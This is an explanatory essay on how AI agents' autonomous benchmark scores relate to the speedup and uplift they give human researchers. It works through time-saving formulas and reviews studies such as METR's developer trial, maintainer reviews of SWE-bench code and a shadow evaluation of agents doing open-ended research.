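# How AI agents score working alone, and how much they speed up the researchers who use them

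## What do autonomous scores and uplift figures measure?

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI models now help with much of this work, and attempts to measure how much they help have produced two kinds of figures, autonomous scores and uplift. An autonomous score is the result an agent gets on a research task when nobody helps it after the instructions. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Uplift is the usual term for how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it.

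An agent that does well alone is often a great help to a researcher, but Chan and colleagues found it unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity. They point out that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and largely leave out the choice of what to research.

### An agent alone with a research task

In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven environments, each a machine learning problem that should take an expert about eight hours. One problem is to repair a language model's embedding, the table that turns words into numbers the model can process. Another involves a small study of scaling laws, the patterns that relate a model's performance to its size and training. The problems have no single right answer, and a program scores how good each result is.

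Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and ran agents on the same problems. Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time budget. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts overtook them when both had longer, because people gained more from extra hours than the agents of 2024 did.

Those results are now out of date. METR later added RE-Bench to a larger suite that needed a pass mark, and set the mark at the average score of the people who had worked for seven to nine hours. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) gave pass rates for two models from the AI company Anthropic, measured about two months apart. On each of four environments, Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 86% on the scaling-law problem and 100% on the other three. Anthropic told METR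 that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR observes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimisation problems of this kind.

### How to calculate a time horizon

Pass rates on different benchmarks are hard to compare. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a common unit, the time that skilled people need for a task. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

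The calculation starts with how long people take to complete each task. Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, including the RE-Bench problems, that range from choosing the right file in a few seconds to solving software problems that take around 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The RE-Bench problems count as eight hours each. For tasks with no usable time, researchers estimated one.

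Each agent then tries each task about eight times, and every try counts as a pass or a fail. The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve puts the agent's chance of success at

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h and β are two numbers that the fit finds for each model. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To read off the horizon at 80% success, one solves the same equation for p = 0.8, which gives h × (1/4)^(1/β).

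Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a slope, β, of roughly 1, which means that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. On this curve, the model would have about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, although a two-hour horizon is often taken to mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always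 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people who don't already know the project, and METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelance contractor.

The estimates are rough. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Better performance can also lower the estimate. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve could be steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5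 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

None of this casts doubt on the general trend of improvement. By May 2026 models had improved so much that METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI research abilities were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But a horizon of any length is still an autonomous score in different units, with researchers included only as a basis for comparison.

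### Speedup, uplift and acceleration

Three further quantities do involve researchers, and public discussion tends to blur them.

Task speedup is the time a person needs for a task without AI, divided by the time they need with it. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) came close to measuring this directly, but it compared two models with each other. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, some using Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. The hours were active human time, which includes the time a person spends attending to the task but not the time when only the agent is working. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8. This figure covers a single task and excludes any speedup from Opus 4.6 over working without AI.

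Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI increases how much a researcher gets done per working hour, across all their work, including tasks where AI is useless.

Progress acceleration is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than they did in an earlier reference period. Anthropic's safety policy includes a version of this measure. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes the policy's threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's pace on well-defined tasks at roughly double the earlier one. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending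 on how one analyses the benchmarks.

### One researcher's week

Ines, an invented researcher, works 40 hours a week at an AI laboratory. Without AI, she spends 10 hours writing code for experiments and 30 on reading, meetings, watching over training runs and deciding what to try next. With an agent, the same code takes her four hours, one giving instructions and three checking and fixing the output. Her task speedup on code is 10 / 4, or 2.5.

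Suppose a new version of the agent raises the pass rate on a coding benchmark from 50% to 80%. Ines's code has to fit a large codebase that the agent has never seen, and she reads everything the agent writes, whether or not it turns out to be right. She still spends about four hours, so her speedup is still 2.5 even though the autonomous score has risen. Her speedup can also change without a change in the score. If the laboratory gives her a better tool for reviewing changes and her four hours become two, her speedup doubles to 5 with the same agent.

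The doubling raises her uplift from 1.18 (40 / 34) to 1.25 (40 / 32), because work that took her 40 hours without AI now takes 32 hours with it, down from 34. Even if the code took no time, the other 30 hours of work would limit her uplift to 1.33 (40 / 30).

Uplift like Ines's speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor than the uplift itself, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If every researcher at the laboratory had Ines's uplift of 1.25 and computing power stayed the same, progress would speed up by a factor of only about 1.13. If the laboratory doubled its computing power for research and uplift stayed the same, progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.37. Progress can therefore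 accelerate with no change in uplift, which is presumably why Anthropic's threshold includes a condition about the cause of the acceleration.

Scientists outside the AI laboratories report something like Ines's situation. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 of them in *AI in Science*. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research, and that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are self-reports, but they fit the idea that saving time at one stage of research can create a backlog at the next.

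### Faster work and more valuable work

The arithmetic so far assumed that Ines does the same work as before, only faster. But when a task takes less time, people usually do more of it, including things that weren't worth the time before. One example, from a survey report by METR (2026), is an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. AI can build it quickly, but it isn't that important to the project and would have taken far longer without AI.

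Suppose Ines spends her eight spare hours on dashboards that would have taken her 32 hours by hand. AI still makes her 1.25 times as fast on the work she would have done anyway. On all the work she actually did, it makes her 1.8 times as fast, because she did 72 hours' worth in 40. Neither figure measures the value of her week. If the dashboards are worth as much to the project as 12 hours of her old work, she has produced 52 hours' worth of value in 40, or 1.3 times as much as before.

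METR expects speed figures to overstate value for this reason, and the technical workers in its survey reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value. Speed figures could also understate value, because they miss cases where AI lets someone do a more valuable task that was out of reach before. Researcher uplift is meant to be a multiplier on a person's contribution to AI research. Value is closer to that than speed is, but it is harder to estimate. Most people have some idea how long a script would have taken them without AI, but much less idea what their month's work would have been worth.

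### Assistance and delegation

How closely an autonomous score relates to uplift depends partly on how people use the agent. In assistance, a person works on the task throughout and uses AI for parts of it. In delegation, a person hands over a whole task and returns to check the result. These are the ends of a range. Chan and colleagues describe a similar range for research as a whole, from AI that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage.

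Much real use falls between delegating work to an AI and using it as an assistant. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. A scientist who asks for a complete analysis and then sends it back for revision has delegated a whole piece of work but stays involved in it.

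In an autonomous evaluation, an agent gets its instructions and works without anyone answering its questions or correcting its course, and a program scores what it submits. As of January 2026, METR's time horizon suite had no tasks that involved a back-and-forth with a person. Scores on such a suite are fairly direct evidence of how well an agent handles delegated work, at least when that work resembles the tasks. Their relevance to assistance, which is how many researchers have used AI, is much less obvious.

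An agent's score when it works alone is not enough by itself to infer task speedup, let alone researcher uplift or progress acceleration. METR notes that estimating speedup from a time horizon would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, on tasks of a given length with an agent of a given horizon. Those measurements require screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools, which are much harder to get than pass rates.

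## How does an agent's success rate translate into time saved?

Even when an agent succeeds, the researcher who delegated the task has to spend time writing the instructions and checking the result. When the agent fails, the researcher also has to finish the task. Anyone who knows how long each of these steps takes can calculate how much time an agent with a given success rate would save.

From here on, let h be the hours the researcher would need alone, not the time horizon it stood for in the formula above. Let s be the time to specify the task, v the time to check the result, and p the agent's chance of success. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do a share r of the original work, where r is 1 if they start from scratch and lower if they can reuse some of what the agent made.

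The researcher always spends s + v, and with probability 1 − p they spend another rh. The expected time is therefore

s + v + (1 − p)rh

and the task speedup is h divided by this. These are hours of active human time, so the agent's running time counts only if the researcher sits and waits for it.

When r = 1, delegating saves time only if p is greater than (s + v) / h, the overhead as a share of the time the task takes by hand. Suppose writing the instructions takes 15 minutes (s = 0.25) and checking the result takes 30 minutes (v = 0.5). If the agent succeeds half the time, a four-hour task takes 0.75 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.75 hours on average, which is 1.45 times as fast as by hand. A one-hour task takes 1.25 hours on average, longer than by hand. To break even, the agent would need to succeed 19% of the time on the four-hour task and 75% of the time on the one-hour task.

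On a 45-minute task, the overhead is also 45 minutes. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would raise the average time to 49.5 minutes, and one that always succeeds would save no time.

Each ten-point increase in the success rate saves 24 minutes on the four-hour task, but it raises the speedup more when the remaining time is already short. Going from 50% to 60% raises the speedup from 1.45 to 1.7, while going from 90% to 100% raises it from 3.5 to 5.3.

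### Useful work from an agent that always fails

An agent can save time even if it never succeeds and so scores zero on a pass-or-fail benchmark. If p = 0 but a failed attempt leaves only 60% of the work to do, the four-hour task takes 0.75 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.15 hours, a speedup of 1.27.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports on an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of the submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation, and many had faulty core code.

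The staff estimated that fixing a submission would take 42 minutes on average, so r was a little over half. With p = 0, the agent would have saved time if instructions and checking together took less than about 36 minutes. With the 45 minutes of overhead assumed above, the total would have been 87 minutes, compared with 78 by hand. The repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, so it is hard to say whether the agent would have saved time on these tasks.

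In principle r can also be greater than 1, because a researcher may spend an hour trying to repair a bad attempt before giving up and starting again.

### Failures that checking misses

The formula so far assumes that the researcher notices every failure. Let q be the chance that checking catches a failure, and L the hours that a missed one eventually costs, for example because later experiments build on a wrong result. The expected time becomes

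s + v + (1 − p)(q × rh + (1 − q) × L)

Take the four-hour task with p = 0.5 and r = 1, and suppose that checking catches 70% of failures and a missed one costs 10 hours. The expected time rises from 2.75 hours to 3.65, and the speedup falls from 1.45 to 1.10. If a missed failure costs more than about 12 hours, it is faster to do the task by hand. (People make unnoticed mistakes in their own work too, and a full comparison would add the cost of those to h.)

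A catch rate of 70% is plausible for code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, the best reviewer's top five findings included 71.9% of the known bugs. The rate may be much lower for research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 found an average of 2.6 out of nine. At q = 0.3, the four-hour task would take 4.85 hours. A researcher who can rerun the agent's code should do better than a peer reviewer with only a manuscript, but I would not assume 70%.

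People also tend to accept an answer they have seen. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

The worst failures may also be the easiest to miss, which would reduce the time an agent saves. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users how agents go wrong when people delegate to them, and the failures that users rated most severe were also those they rated hardest to notice. Suppose half of all failures waste 2 hours if missed and checking catches 90% of them, while the other half waste 18 hours and checking catches 50%. Checking still catches 70% of failures on average, and the average failure still wastes 10 hours if missed, but the four-hour task now takes 4.45 hours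 instead of 3.65, so the agent no longer saves time.

### When to stop checking

A researcher can also skip the check, but then every failure goes uncaught and the expected time is s + (1 − p)L. Checking saves time only if v is less than (1 − p) × q × (L − rh). With a 70% catch rate and a 10-hour loss from each missed failure, skipping the check on the four-hour task is faster once the agent succeeds more than 88% of the time. If each missed failure wastes 100 hours, that threshold rises to 99.3%.

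Checking the agent's work limits the speedup on the four-hour task to 5.3 times, even if the agent is perfect. If the researcher skips the check, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time speeds up the task by about 11 times, assuming a missed failure adds 10 hours of work. The last few percentage points of reliability can therefore be worth more than all the earlier ones. Going from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than going from 40% to 45%, as Tom Cunningham notes in his July survey of measures, *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, 2026).

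Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model this choice for a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how hard to check the result. More checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns. In the model, a small difference in how well a worker detects errors can change the best choice from doing the work by hand to delegating it. The worker's losses are also separate from the employer's, so a worker who loses little from a missed error will check less than the employer would like. A more capable AI can make this worse by leading people who are poor at checking to delegate more.

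Huang and colleagues illustrated their model with records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI's output. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time, a speedup of 1.48. But the share of cases with every diagnosis correct fell from 44.7% to 39.5%, and the clinician's estimated chance of catching an AI error under the model was only 9%. Data from one clinician is only an illustration, but measuring only time would have shown a clear gain and missed the drop in accuracy.

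### OpenAI's calculation in GDPval

OpenAI published a similar calculation in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. Experts compared each model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The model's win rate, w, is how often the experts preferred its work.

For a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as

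M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's running time, R the time to review its work and H the professional's own time. On the 220 tasks they analysed, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the comparisons, which gives an expected time of 360 minutes and a speedup of 1.12. If one ignores review and rework, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and trying it first would have slowed people down, with a speedup of 0.87.

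This is the formula from the start of the section with r set to 1, the model's running time added, and s, the time spent writing instructions, left out. GPT-5 saves only 44 minutes per task by this calculation, so the gain disappears if the professional needs longer than that to write the instructions. GDPval's prompts set out the full context of each task, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse. A person who saves time by writing shorter instructions may therefore lose it again because the model's success rate, p, is lower.

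Setting r to 1 has the opposite effect, because it assumes that people redo every task on which the model lost to the professional. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing results, they called only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If people redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, the speedup would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. So p can vary widely for the same model on the same tasks, depending on what the user will accept.

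About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that could cause physical harm. Patwardhan and colleagues say their calculation doesn't capture the consequences of such mistakes. If the reviewer missed all of them and they wasted an average of about 47 hours each, they would cancel the time saved by trying GPT-5 once.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a person who keeps asking the model until it produces something acceptable. The expected time is then (M + R) / w, and GPT-5's speedup rises to 1.39. This assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, but agents often fail repeatedly at the same tasks, as METR found with GPT-5. On a task that the model can't do, the retries would never end. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the estimated speedup could instead be too low, because people can correct their prompts between attempts and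 get faster at reviewing.

Win rates have risen a lot since then. OpenAI reports a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, counting ties as successes. If review and running times were the same as for GPT-5, one try would give a speedup of 2.3. A model that never failed would reach only 3.6 with those times, so most of the remaining gain would have to come from faster review.

*Management as AI superpower*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, calculates the time saved by using GPT-5.2, which matched or beat the experts 72% of the time. For a seven-hour task that takes an hour to evaluate, the average saving is three hours by the post's estimate. Multiplying seven hours by 72% gives about five hours. Subtracting the hour of evaluation leaves four, or three if writing the prompt also takes an hour.

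### How task length changes the result

Longer tasks leave more time to save, but agents fail at them more often. In GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. METR's time horizon curve relates an agent's chance of success to task length. With the curve's slope, β, set to 1, that chance is 1 / (1 + task length / time horizon). The table uses this formula with the same 45 minutes of overhead, r = 1, and a check that catches every failure.

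| Task length | Success rate, 4-hour horizon | Speedup | Success rate, 16-hour horizon | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 1.05 | 94% | 1.24 |
| 2 hours | 67% | 1.41 | 89% | 2.06 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1.45 | 80% | 2.58 |
| 8 hours | 33% | 1.32 | 67% | 2.34 |
| 16 hours | 20% | 1.18 | 50% | 1.83 |

Medium-length tasks gain the most, because overhead takes up most of the time on short tasks and rework takes up most of it on long ones. Quadrupling the horizon raises the best speedup in the table from 1.45 to 2.58, which is less than double.

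The bottom rows are the least reliable. Nobody can properly check 16 hours of work in 30 minutes, and in GDPval the average review took 27% as long as the average task. On the other hand, a failed attempt at a long task may leave a lot of usable work, which would make r lower than 1.

### From one task to a week

Suppose AI speeds up a share a of a researcher's work by a factor k. The rest of the work still takes 1 − a of the original time, and the faster part takes a / k, so the whole week speeds up by

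1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For Ines, the invented researcher, a is 0.25 and k is 2.5, which gives an uplift of 1.18, as before. If she used AI on twice as much of her work at the same speedup, her uplift would rise to 1.43, compared with 1.25 if the speedup doubled instead.

When AI speeds up some tasks more than others, the overall speedup is the total time the tasks take without AI divided by the total time they take with it, not the average of the individual speedups. If AI makes half of a week's work 5.3 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the average speedup is about 3.2, but the whole week's work gets done only 1.7 times as fast.

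The uplift from an agent also depends on which tasks people give it, because delegating some tasks can take more time than it saves. For example, a researcher's 40-hour week might consist of five four-hour tasks, five one-hour tasks and 15 hours of reading and meetings. If the researcher delegates all ten tasks to the agent that succeeds half the time, the week's work takes 35 hours, an uplift of 1.14. If they delegate only the four-hour tasks, it takes 33.75 hours, an uplift of 1.19.

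The share a has to come from a week without AI, which is easy to get wrong when the only records come from people who already use it. Ines now spends 4 of her 34 hours on code, or 12%. Using 12% as a would give an uplift of 1.08 instead of 1.18. If b is the same share measured in the new, shorter week, the correct formula is (1 − b) + bk, which gives 1.18.

### What an autonomous score leaves out

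An autonomous score provides only one of these numbers, p, and only for the benchmark's own tasks and grading method. The benchmark's designers wrote the instructions in advance and a program checks the results, so the score doesn't measure s or v. A pass-or-fail score also counts a nearly finished attempt the same as a useless one, so it doesn't measure r.

Some of the measures in Cunningham's survey help estimate how much time or money an agent saves. Cunningham uses curves to show how the scores of agents and people rise as they spend more money or time on a task. An ordinary benchmark result is one point on the agent's curve. With both curves, one can calculate how much a person would have to spend to match the agent's score, then subtract what the agent spent. Cunningham calls the largest such difference, over all possible budgets, the human-relative expenditure saving.

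This measure counts partial work. In the example with p = 0 and r = 0.6, the agent's attempt replaces 1.6 hours of the researcher's work. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes 0.75 hours, so the researcher saves 0.85 hours. But calculating the measure requires a graded score and data on how people's scores improve with time, which few benchmarks have. It is also accurate only if a person can carry on from the agent's work as easily as from their own.

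Cunningham suggests using the same measures for a person and an agent working together, though comparisons with human effort stop being useful once the pair can beat any score a person reaches alone. The survey considers GDPval's calculation less than true collaboration because it follows a fixed rule about who does the task and when. The same is true of the formula in this section, which describes delegation with one handover and one check. When an agent assists a researcher instead, there may be no distinct point where the agent succeeds or fails. The formula also doesn't cover a researcher who supervises several agents at once, where output per hour of attention matters more than the time per task.

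Even p can depend heavily on the grader. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written code. On average, the agents' success rates were 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

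METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would. Some of the rejections were for code quality alone, which may be quick to fix, so a lower p could come with a lower r. Still, METR thinks the gap makes it a little less surprising that open-source developers in one of its earlier studies worked more slowly with early-2025 AI, even though the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's issues on their own.

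## Why can high autonomous scores overstate the help researchers get?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the METR trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI. The trial ran between February and June 2025, and its headline figure is out of date because the models are about two years old. Some of the possible reasons for the slowdown, however, would also apply to a much better agent.

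### Experts on familiar ground

The trial had 16 developers, who worked on large open-source projects that they knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

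Becker and colleagues had the developers define the tasks before the coin flip because AI can raise other measures of output without any real gain. Code can get longer, for example, or developers can split the same work into more pieces.

When the developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and ran Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in it. They could also work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

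They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, a task speedup of about 1.3. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, a task speedup of 0.84. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts who knew the design were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure is adjusted for that.

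Screen recordings give an idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. They said it did worse in large, complex projects and lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years. It was also unreliable. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The evidence was mixed or unclear for ten other explanations and went against the remaining six.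 For instance, the developers mostly used the best models of the time and very rarely used AI when the coin flip had ruled it out. The trial was too small to settle how much any one factor mattered.

An agent that saves a newcomer time can slow down someone who knows the project well. The agent from the earlier example, which succeeds half the time, speeds up a four-hour task but slows down a one-hour task. The same work could take a newcomer four hours and the person who wrote the code one hour. The expert may be quicker at giving instructions and checking the result, but would save time only if the two together took less than half an hour. Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, so they suggest larger savings than an expert on that project would see.

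This can't be the whole explanation, because the developers could have left the AI off. If they lost time, they must have used it on tasks where it didn't help, and their estimates afterwards suggest that most didn't notice. A few may have knowingly accepted the delay, since some said working with AI took less effort. Others said the experiment led them to use AI more than they normally would, but the slowdown was similar among those who said they used it as much as usual.

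One participant found the result plausible for these tasks and tools but objected to broader readings of it. This developer had not submitted large, open-ended new work, which was hard to define as tasks for the trial, or tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. AI might have saved more time on those. The developer also thought the models had improved so much in the few months since that still citing the result three months later would be a mistake. METR's estimate for this developer ran from a very large slowdown to a 40% speedup, so it could neither confirm nor refute the developer's impression.

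Another common objection is that the developers lacked practice with Cursor. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had slowed down about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But fifty hours is little more than a working week, so several months of practice might still have helped.

The 19% is therefore no guide to what a developer would gain or lose with the agents of late 2026. METR tried to update it with a later experiment, but that had its own problems because developers held back some tasks. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed remains more relevant, because so many current uplift figures are self-reported. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was about 1.5 times the real figure. In 2026, technical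 workers reported a median speedup of 3 times to METR. If they overestimated by the same factor, their real speedup would be about 2 times, which is still large. Nobody knows whether the same error applies to them.

### Code that passes the tests

Code that passes automated tests can still fall short of what a project's maintainers want. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed, even though the changes were mostly small (the original human solutions averaged about 17 lines).

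The solutions came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a tool for testing code). They reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, but METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Because the agents had not been told to write tests, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which made the standard easier than usual for the AI to meet.

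Maintainers disagree about which changes are good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. This adjustment reduced the gap between the maintainers' verdicts and the test results from 35 percentage points to 24.

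Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes passed the tests but broke something elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the problem.

The maintainers also rejected a third of the human code, which could mean they were being too strict about details. To check, METR counted a change as a success if a maintainer judged it to be more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

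Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that coding benchmarks often take their tests from the original developer's change. These tests check for that particular solution and may reject a different one that works just as well. This was rare in METR's study, where the maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue. But the study used SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests, so other benchmarks may reject valid solutions more often.

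Claude Opus 4 passed the benchmark's tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers approved hardly any more of its work. On many issues, the newer model's code worked but its quality was too poor to accept. Working code still helps the person who has to finish the job, because it lowers r, the share of the work left after a failure, even if the success rate doesn't rise.

METR estimated that approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores over the whole period. I would put little weight on this trend, because it shrinks to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, if we count only models that were the best available at release.

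Apart from the lack of feedback, METR thinks better prompts and a better setup around the model could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and later models may well do better.

But if a maintainer has to read the code, explain what is wrong and read it again, both the agent's success rate and v, the time spent checking, go up. A researcher who hears that an agent resolves 60% of issues and expects to review each solution once, quickly, would still save less time than that figure suggests. The time saved would match the figure only if the agent produced acceptable code the first time or got useful comments from something other than the researcher, such as another AI.

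### Questions that no program can grade

A lot of research consists of decisions that can't be checked with a test, such as which hypothesis to pursue and when to give up on it. Benchmark designers tend to leave these out because they prefer automatic grading, which is cheap and easy to repeat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to test agents on such decisions using what they call shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

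Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data that differ from the data it learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments on GPUs, the chips that AI models run on.

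Both of the agent's papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing almost impossible to follow.

The engineering, in contrast, went well. The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing machines and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before the experiment, nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

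The agents struggled mostly with judgement. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could. One of the paper's authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours.

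They also managed their resources poorly. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and had been told to use it. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been sufficient grounds for the conference to reject them without review.

The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments as they worked, and their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. The AI reviews had already included many of the human reviewers' main complaints, but they also listed so many minor points that the agents gave the main complaints no special weight.

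Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Such bias could more easily explain a lukewarm review than a 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others can judge. They also repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own coding agent to see whether a different model would do better, but it failed in nearly all the same ways.

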